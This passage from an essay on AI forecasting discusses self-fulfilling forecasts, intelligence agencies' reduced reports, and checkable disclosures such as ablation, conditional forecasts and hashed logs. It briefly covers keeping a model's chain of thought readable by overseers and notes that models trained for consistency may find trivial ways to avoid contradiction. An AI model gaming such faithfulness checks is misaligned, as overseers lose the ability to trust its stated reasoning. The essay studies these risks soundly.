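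The usual answer is to keep the published rationale separate from the model's chain of thought. The developer trains the model to write a rationale for readers, but leaves the chain of thought untrained and lets overseers read it. This may not fully work, because habits a model learns in one kind of writing could spread to the other. It also means customers never see the text overseers rely on.

### When the number changes the outcome

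Withholding a forecast's reasons does not prevent harm from people reacting to its probability. Their reactions can make the event more likely (a *self-fulfilling* forecast) or less likely (a *self-defeating* one).

Bank runs are the classic example of a self-fulfilling forecast. Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability that a sound bank will fail this month. If the forecast is 2%, depositors stay calm and the chance is 2%, but if it is 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are well calibrated. The one that causes the run even gets a slightly better (lower) expected Brier score, at 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, compared with 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02, for the harmless one. A developer who trained a system on the scores of its own published forecasts would therefore be rewarding it for causing the run. Training on past questions avoids this,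 because those forecasts could not have influenced anyone.

A forecast's effect on the outcome will usually be smaller, and a forecaster can try to allow for it. Suppose a Norvanian rice ban has a 28% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast raises that chance by 0.2 points, because importers buy early and run down stocks. The calibrated forecast *p* then satisfies *p* = 28 + 0.2*p*, which gives 35%. An importer who sees only that number can't tell that seven points come from the forecast.

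Bostrom describes a similar effect on social norms. People act more honestly if they believe corruption is rare in their society, so a true report that it is common could make it more common.

Self-defeating forecasts, which prompt people to prevent what was predicted, are often the most useful ones, but they can look like mistakes. Suppose an AI gives each of 100 water utilities a 30% chance of an attack, and so many of them improve their security that only 15 are attacked. The forecasts will look twice as high as they should have been. The forecaster can avoid this by stating what each probability assumes, such as "30% if the utility changes nothing, 10% if it replaces its old equipment by June". In this case, the added detail makes the forecast easier to score and more useful, because the utility can see how much replacing the equipment would reduce its risk.

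A forecast of someone's own choice may affect that person even if they never see the number. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran four experiments with 1,305 people, based on Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle. In the main version, Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. People could take both boxes or only Box B. They were told that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if it had predicted they would take only Box B. The contents of Box B could no longer change, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone.

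In the first experiment, 41% of people still took only Box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel had determined its contents. In the second, the shares were 42% to 45% with the AI and 15% with the random method. No AI had predicted anything, and people were told nothing about the supposed AI's accuracy. The researchers calculated that these choices lowered average earnings by 10.7% if Box B was always full and by 42.9% if it was always empty.

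The effect also occurs with predictions attributed to human experts. In imagined situations such as a job interview, people gave up the guaranteed benefit in 26.7% of cases when an AI had supposedly predicted their choice, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when nobody had.

In the last experiment, people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each. For half of them, the AI always predicted they would take both boxes, and for the other half, only Box B. Overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% although the predictions never changed, which Naito and Shirado interpret as a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the rise came from people whose Box B was empty every time. They had an ordinary reason to start taking the dollar in the other box too, so the rise isn't evidence that the AI's authority made them follow its prediction. Published forecasts also rarely determine a reader's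 reward, as the predictions did here. The first two experiments are better evidence that believing a prediction can change a decision, and they suggest caution with forecasts such as "this student will probably drop out".

### One judgment in several versions

Intelligence agencies have long had to warn people without exposing their sources, so they issue versions of the same judgment with different amounts of evidence. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive, sets the rules for *tearlines*, portions of a report that give its substance without identifying sensitive sources or methods. An agency can release them to people who aren't allowed to see the rest.

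The directive gives priority to information that could help prevent domestic threats. This information should go to whoever has the legal authority to act on it, including people outside the federal government. An unevaluated report that names a specific American target must come with an unclassified tearline, so a water utility whose staff have no security clearance could still receive a warning. The tearline must label the source's credibility as "undetermined" or "potentially credible" and include as much context about it as possible without revealing the source. If the agency later revises its assessment of the source, it must tell the recipients.

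A reduced version may omit material from the original but may not contradict it. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) requires the facts, judgments, confidence levels and language of probability to match across versions. An AI company following this rule could send the utility the full evidence chain, send its neighbours a general warning about old equipment, and publish only a national estimate. It could not tell the utility that its risk was 30% and, to avoid alarm, tell the public it was 15%.

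The October 2002 estimate on Iraq shows why such a rule is necessary. The public got a shorter "white paper", and the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* describes the differences a Senate committee later found between it and the secret version. The secret version included the caveat that "we have little specific information" on Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile before it estimated the stockpile's size. The public version gave an estimate without the caveat. Judgments that had begun with "we assess" became plain statements of fact. Officials said they had removed "we assess" for stylistic reasons, because they did not know in whose name the paper would appear. The public version also left out the Air Force's dissent about Iraqi drones and added that Iraq might use biological weapons against the American homeland.

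Officials had a better excuse for one of the white paper's omissions. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for a nuclear programme, but the Department of Energy thought they were probably for something else. The white paper mentioned that some specialists disagreed, but not that they included the government's own nuclear experts. Officials said they did not reveal disputes between agencies in public papers because Iraq might learn which cover story would sound plausible. That risk is real, but the omission also deprived the public of the best reason to doubt that the tubes were for a nuclear programme.

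Readers can miss something important even when a public report has the same conclusions as the classified version. In January 2017, ODNI released a public version of an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 American election. *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017) explains that the public version omits much of the supporting information because releasing it would expose sources and make it harder to collect intelligence in future. One judgment was that Vladimir Putin had aspired to help Donald Trump win. The public could see that the CIA and FBI had high confidence in this and the National Security Agency only moderate confidence, but not why they differed.

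CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) found that the judgment that Putin aspired to help Trump win had depended heavily on one highly classified report and did not merit high confidence. It also found that the assessment had left out some credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent. The review did not dispute the quality of the central report, and it considered the assessment as a whole defensible. Trump's own CIA director had ordered the review, which is a reason to read its criticisms with some care. The Senate Intelligence Committee, whose members had read the secret version, had earlier found the assessment coherent and well constructed. The public can compare the two verdicts but can't check either against the evidence.

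Readers of a reduced version have to trust that the missing evidence exists, that it supports the judgment and that the writers have not hidden evidence against it. In 2017, readers would have learned much of what they needed to know from a sentence such as "This judgment rests mainly on one report." Moscow might also have learned from it that there was a single well-placed source to look for. An AI company that withholds a customer's document should normally include such a sentence, because doing so seldom puts anyone in that kind of danger.

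## What could a forecaster show that others can check?

Readers need to trust a forecaster less if it publishes things they can score, look up or recalculate. They can use these without believing an AI's description of its own reasoning.

Suppose Halvik, a dairy company, wants to buy its rival Brenna, and the national competition authority is investigating whether the merger would raise milk prices. An investor with shares in Brenna asks an AI system whether the authority will approve the merger by 30 September. Here is its answer, in which every detail is invented:

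| Part of the forecast | What the system publishes |
|---|---|
| Probability | 62% |
| Base rate | The authority approved 16 of the last 40 mergers it investigated in depth (40%). |
| Company filing, 3 March | Halvik offers to sell 14 dairies to a competitor. Without this source, the forecast is 48%. |
| Newspaper, 10 March | Officials are inclined to accept the offer. Without this source, the forecast is 61%. |
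| Trade magazine, 11 March | Officials are inclined to accept the offer. Without this source, the forecast is 62%. |
| Newspaper and magazine | Without both, the forecast is 54%. |
| Ten separate runs | 48, 54, 57, 60, 61, 63, 65, 68, 70 and 74% |
| If Brenna's customers support the offer (60% chance) | 80% |
| If they do not (40% chance) | 35% |

### A scored record

The investor should first look at how the system has done on similar questions. Suppose it has a Brier score of 0.19 on 50 earlier merger decisions, 40% of which were approvals. Answering 40% every time would have scored 0.24, so the record is encouraging. But 50 questions are too few for fine comparisons. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave 62% on all 50, luck would typically move its average score by about 0.016, which is enough to hide a real difference between two good forecasters.

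A forecaster's record also depends on which questions it is scored on. Alur and colleagues report that Bridgewater's system, the AIA Forecaster, scored 0.075 on ForecastBench's market questions, beating the market price's 0.097 (lower is better). On a harder set from actively traded markets, it scored 0.126 and lost to the price, which scored 0.111. Combining the two, with about two-thirds of the weight on the price, gave a better score than either alone, 0.106. A record can therefore show that a forecaster adds something to the market price, even if nobody can identify what it adds.

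A track record also applies only to the set-up that was tested. On 64 live markets, the same system scored 0.100 with its search tool and 0.361 without it, which is worse than always answering 50%. Seeing a market price makes a similar difference. Dominus calculated that ForecastBench's baseline models typically scored 68.1 on the benchmark's index for market questions when they saw the crowd's probability and 51.5 when they did not, which is barely better than always answering 50%. A record earned with market prices in the prompt is therefore poor evidence of how well a system would forecast a merger that has no betting market.

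Developers can build a track record quickly by using questions that have already resolved. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a test by FutureSearch in which AI agents answer 1,907 such questions while searching a frozen snapshot of the internet, so scores are available at once. A newer model may have learned some of the outcomes in training. Using unresolved questions avoids this risk but means waiting months for the outcomes.

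A developer could also test many versions and publish only the luckiest record. One respondent quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* raised a similar worry, that with many AI systems tested on ForecastBench every two weeks, one will eventually do well by chance. The remedy is to register each version and its forecasts in advance and publish all the scores. Even then, readers can't tell from an excellent record whether the merger forecast is one of the system's mistakes.

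### Dated sources and repeated runs

The system can save each page it used, along with the date and the passage it relied on. This takes little effort, and a program can check that every quoted passage appears on the saved page. A person still has to judge whether the passage supports the forecast.

In the merger example, the passages show that the newspaper and the magazine both rely on "a person close to the investigation", so the investor should probably count them as one source. The dates show that the system used nothing published after 11 March. If the head of the authority resigned on 14 March, the investor knows that the 62% doesn't reflect the resignation. But a list of sources can't show what the search missed, or whether the listed sources affected the forecast.

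Publishing the separate runs takes no extra computation if the system already makes them. Alur and colleagues use ten per question because, on one set of questions, the average of ten scored 0.114 and a single run scored 0.118 (lower is better). The ten merger runs have a standard deviation of 7.8 points, so their average has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the forecast is 62% on Monday and 60% on Tuesday, the investor therefore has no reason to think anything happened in between.

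A narrow spread doesn't mean a forecast is right. If all ten runs read the same false newspaper report, they may agree closely and all be wrong.

### Taking sources away and changing them

Ablation, which means rerunning a forecast with a source removed, can show which sources mattered, as it did in the earlier tests on AI forecasters. When the developer reruns the merger forecast without the company filing, the average probability falls from 62% to 48%. Testing each source and then the two news reports together takes 40 more runs. At a hypothetical 50 cents per run, that adds $20 to the cost of a $5 forecast.

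With ten runs per version, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 14-point fall without the filing is clear, the 8-point fall without both news reports is probably real, and the 1-point fall without the newspaper could easily be noise. The developer would need about 20 runs of each version for a 5-point shift to reach two standard errors.

Removing one source at a time can hide the importance of a story that several sources carry. Here, each news report seems worthless when removed alone, because the other contains the same leak, but removing both causes an 8-point drop. A developer should group sources that repeat each other before testing them. The system also has to work from a saved set of articles during the test, since an agent that can search freely may find the missing story on another site.

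Ablation shows that the filing mattered, but not which part mattered or whether the filing deserved so much weight. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific test of a model's stated reasons. A tester finds the factors that the chain of thought called decisive, changes them in the prompt and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the merger rationale calls the sale of 14 dairies decisive, the tester rewrites the filing so that Halvik refuses to sell any. The tester also edits the news reports, because they mention officials' view of the offer. If the forecast stays near 62%, the offer was not decisive.

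Pres and colleagues would also use this kind of test to train models. That is riskier because a model can become consistent by changing either its explanations or its forecasts to fit the other. A model that had wrongly called the newspaper decisive might learn to overreact to newspapers. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that training for consistency could restrict a model in ways that hurt its performance, and that models may find trivial ways to avoid contradiction. For example, a forecaster could pass every test by naming only obvious factors, such as the authority announcing its decision.

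### A formula the reader can change

The system could also publish a small model of the question. The model might start from the 40% base rate, which is odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 1.75 for the offer and by 1.4 for the leak gives odds of about 1.63 to 1, or a probability of 62%.

An investor who suspects that Halvik's own advisers planted the leak can replace 1.4 with 1 and get 54%. Another might count only food mergers as comparable. If the authority approved six of the last ten, the base rate becomes 60% and the forecast 79%. Comparing the two changes shows that the choice of past cases affects the forecast more than the leak does, which a reader might not have guessed from a written argument.

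A language model can write such a formula in seconds, but it can also choose multipliers that give the number it already had. The reruns provide a check. The formula implies 48% without the offer and 54% without the leak, and both figures match the reruns. If the rerun without the filing had given 60%, the formula might still be a reasonable argument about the merger, but it would be a poor description of the system.

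### Conditional forecasts

The authority will ask Brenna's customers about Halvik's offer and publish a summary in June. The system gives a 60% chance that most customers will support the offer, an 80% chance of approval if they do, and a 35% chance if they don't. Together, these give the headline forecast of 62%, because 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 35% = 48% + 14% = 62%.

If the investor has heard that the big supermarkets dislike the offer, she might put the chance of support at 40% instead. Her forecast is then 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 35% = 53%.

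The best question to condition on is the one whose answer is expected to improve the forecast most. If the probabilities are right, the expected Brier score is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236 before anyone knows what the customers think, and 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.187 afterwards, an improvement of 0.049. A public endorsement by the economy minister has a 10% chance and would raise the forecast to 90%. Without it, the forecast would be about 59%. The endorsement would move the forecast further than the customers' support would, but finding out whether it happens improves the expected score by only 0.009, because it probably won't.

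The system should produce the three probabilities and the headline forecast in separate runs, because a model that produces all four numbers in one run can adjust them until they are consistent. If the numbers from separate runs are inconsistent, the developer can investigate why. This check takes perhaps 30 extra runs.

Agreement doesn't show that the conditional forecasts are accurate. Chances of 70% and 50% would also give a weighted average of 62%. Only the forecast whose condition comes true can be scored, so building a record takes more questions. Researchers also suspect that AI forecasters are weaker on conditional questions.

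A conditional forecast also doesn't predict what an action would cause. The chance of approval might be lower in cases where Halvik offers to sell 20 dairies instead of 14, because companies tend to offer more when the authority has serious objections. That wouldn't mean that offering more would hurt Halvik.

### Will the forecast change as promised?

The investor also learns from the conditional forecasts what to expect in June. If the customers support the offer, the system's forecast should move to about 80%. Directive 203 calls for similar indicators from analysts, but a model's list of what would change its forecast is a prediction about its own behaviour and may be wrong.

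In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) asked six models to forecast Metaculus questions before and after seeing a news item, using 1,613 pairs of questions and news items. The best model's forecast moved in the same direction as the Metaculus crowd's, or stayed the same when the crowd's did, only 35% of the time. Guessing at random among up, down and no change would be right a third of the time. When the researchers asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best result was 49%. That result fell to 44% when the model also saw all the earlier news.

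Yuan and colleagues concluded that models respond far too little to new evidence. But the test was rather hard on the models, which had to give probabilities on a ten-step scale, while even a tiny change in the crowd's forecast counted as a move. The models were also given only a title and a headline, while the crowd could read anything. And because the models were small (1.5 to 8 billion parameters), the result may not apply to current commercial systems.

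Newer models do better on a simpler task. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested how models judged everyday situations before and after learning one more fact. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain until you hear about a water-splashing festival nearby. In all 15 set-ups, including ones with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models' judgments moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 points. In 13 of the set-ups, the shift was 2 to 9 points smaller when the fact began with "Someone said that".

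Jhang doesn't claim that the moves were the right size, because the data show only which direction was right. Jhang also notes that Yuan and colleagues did not directly compare the size of the models' moves with the crowd's. So there is decent evidence that current models adjust their forecasts in the right direction after a clear, relevant fact, but little evidence that a forecaster will move to the probability it said it would.

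The developer can test this promise before June by adding an invented announcement of customer support to the saved articles and running the forecast ten more times. A result of 78% would be fine, but 66% would mean that either the conditional forecast or the system's handling of news needs fixing. A tournament score may not reveal this problem, since Metaculus does not require bots to update their forecasts in its normal AI tournaments.

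### Do readers benefit?

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that people can use information about what would change a prediction. In the study, 236 people estimated house prices with help from an AI. One group saw only the AI's prediction, and another also saw how important each feature of the house was. The other two groups saw what would change the prediction, one as a single example and the other as a range of values. For the merger, a single example would be "The forecast would fall below 50% if Halvik sold six dairies", and a range would be "if Halvik sold eight or fewer".

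People who saw ranges made significantly better estimates than people who saw only the prediction. Single examples improved estimates about three-quarters as much, but that improvement narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.079). Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the types of explanation, although they call ranges clearly superior. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that ranges are better than no explanation than that ranges are better than single examples.

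The people who saw ranges were also more likely to let the AI make the estimate for them, which was probably wise, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. But this effect of ranges disappeared when three of the house's ten features were hidden, and a forecast almost always has hidden features. No explanation made people better at predicting the AI's estimate for a new house. So a reader who understands what would change the merger forecast may be no better at guessing the system's forecast for the next merger.

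### A sealed log

Some evidence is too sensitive or bulky to publish, but an auditor can still check it. When making the forecast, the developer can save every prompt, search result, run and calculation in one file and publish the file's *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing even one character of the file would change the hash. If the investor later suspects that the developer added a source after the event, an auditor can open the file, recalculate its hash and compare it with the published one.

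Sealing a log costs very little, but hiring a competent auditor is expensive. A developer could therefore pay to audit only a random sample, as suggested earlier for checking the links in rationales.

The hash proves that nobody has changed the file since the hash was published, but not that the file was complete. A dishonest developer could also publish hashes of two logs, one with a forecast of 90% and another with 10%, then reveal only the log with the better forecast. To prevent this, someone other than the developer should keep a public list with one log per question. An auditor may also be unable to reproduce the forecast exactly, because runs vary and developers retire old models. The log would still show what the model read and wrote, though not why it gave that probability.

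### What forecasters disclose now

Tournaments differ greatly in what they require. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* required bots to post a comment explaining their reasoning with each forecast. Bot makers had to be willing to share their code or a description of the bot, and to let Metaculus inspect the code. The requirement for reasons goes back to 2024, when Metaculus' *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* said that it was important to understand why bots make their forecasts and that forecasts without a rationale would not count.

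These rules guarantee that a rationale exists, but not that it describes how the bot reached its number. GreeneiBot2, the spring 2026 winner, is not open source, but its maker published an overview of its search tools and models. Metaculus shared the overview but warned that it did not regard any part as an explanation of the bot's success.

ForecastBench lets entrants use any method and does not require them to publish their code, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. Entrants have a day to forecast 500 questions. The organisers publish each set of forecasts a day later, before most of the outcomes are known, so nobody can quietly change a bad forecast afterwards. But some entrants are anonymous, and others reveal little about their methods. Torchcast, which had the top three places on a preliminary leaderboard in July, told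 the Forecasting Research Institute that it used a "proprietary multi-agent architecture".

The AIA Forecaster's technical report describes the steps between the runs and the final number in unusual detail. The supervisor's revised forecast replaces the average only if the supervisor has high confidence in the change. The report also gives the constant used in the final correction, which multiplies the log odds by √3. The same correction would raise the merger system's published forecast from 62% to 70%. A reader who knew the constant could undo the correction before combining the forecast with others.

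World Monitor, an online service, gives the market price a weight of 0.4 and its own estimate a weight of 0.6, according to its documentation. If the market price for the merger were 70% and the published forecast 62%, a reader could work out that the service's own estimate was about 57% and avoid counting the market twice. World Monitor also publishes grades for its forecasts, but not all the projections behind them.

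Companies that sell forecasts mostly provide explanations in prose. FutureSearch's forecasting tool gives a forecast and a rationale for every question, according to its documentation, *Forecast*, which includes examples of conditional scenarios for OpenAI's stock market listing. Mantic has described its system in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. One group of agents does the research, and a language model then reasons from the results to a probability distribution. Good Judgment, the Swift Centre and Samotsvety, which sell human forecasts, give their clients private justifications, according to the 2024 essay *The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting*. Outsiders therefore can't compare how good those justifications are.

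Someone who asks a general chatbot about the merger can check less. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, said that users might see a summary of the chain of thought but not the text itself, partly for competitive reasons. They also told models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, but in ordinary words unless the user asks for numbers, so an investor who wants a probability should ask for one.

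In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to express calibrated uncertainty and to show reasoning that reflects what really drives its behaviour. This is closer to a promise of faithfulness, but it is still a goal, and testing whether Claude meets it takes experiments like the ones with planted hints.

### When the law requires an explanation

Some laws require explanations for forecasts about individual people. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan can itself be such a decision, if a lender relies heavily on the result. In a 2025 case about another credit score, the court added that a complex formula is not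 a sufficient explanation. It suggested that a company might instead explain how different personal data would have changed the result, much like the explanations that Röber and colleagues tested. American lenders must also give specific reasons when they refuse credit, even if an algorithm made the prediction.

The merger forecast concerns two companies and a public authority, so these rules would not give the investor a right to an explanation, but financial law might. EU rules on investment recommendations require anyone who professionally recommends a share to label forecasts as forecasts, name the important sources and state the main assumptions. A service that published only "62%" would probably not be covered, but one that told its clients to buy Brenna's shares because of that 62% would probably have to state the main assumptions behind the forecast.
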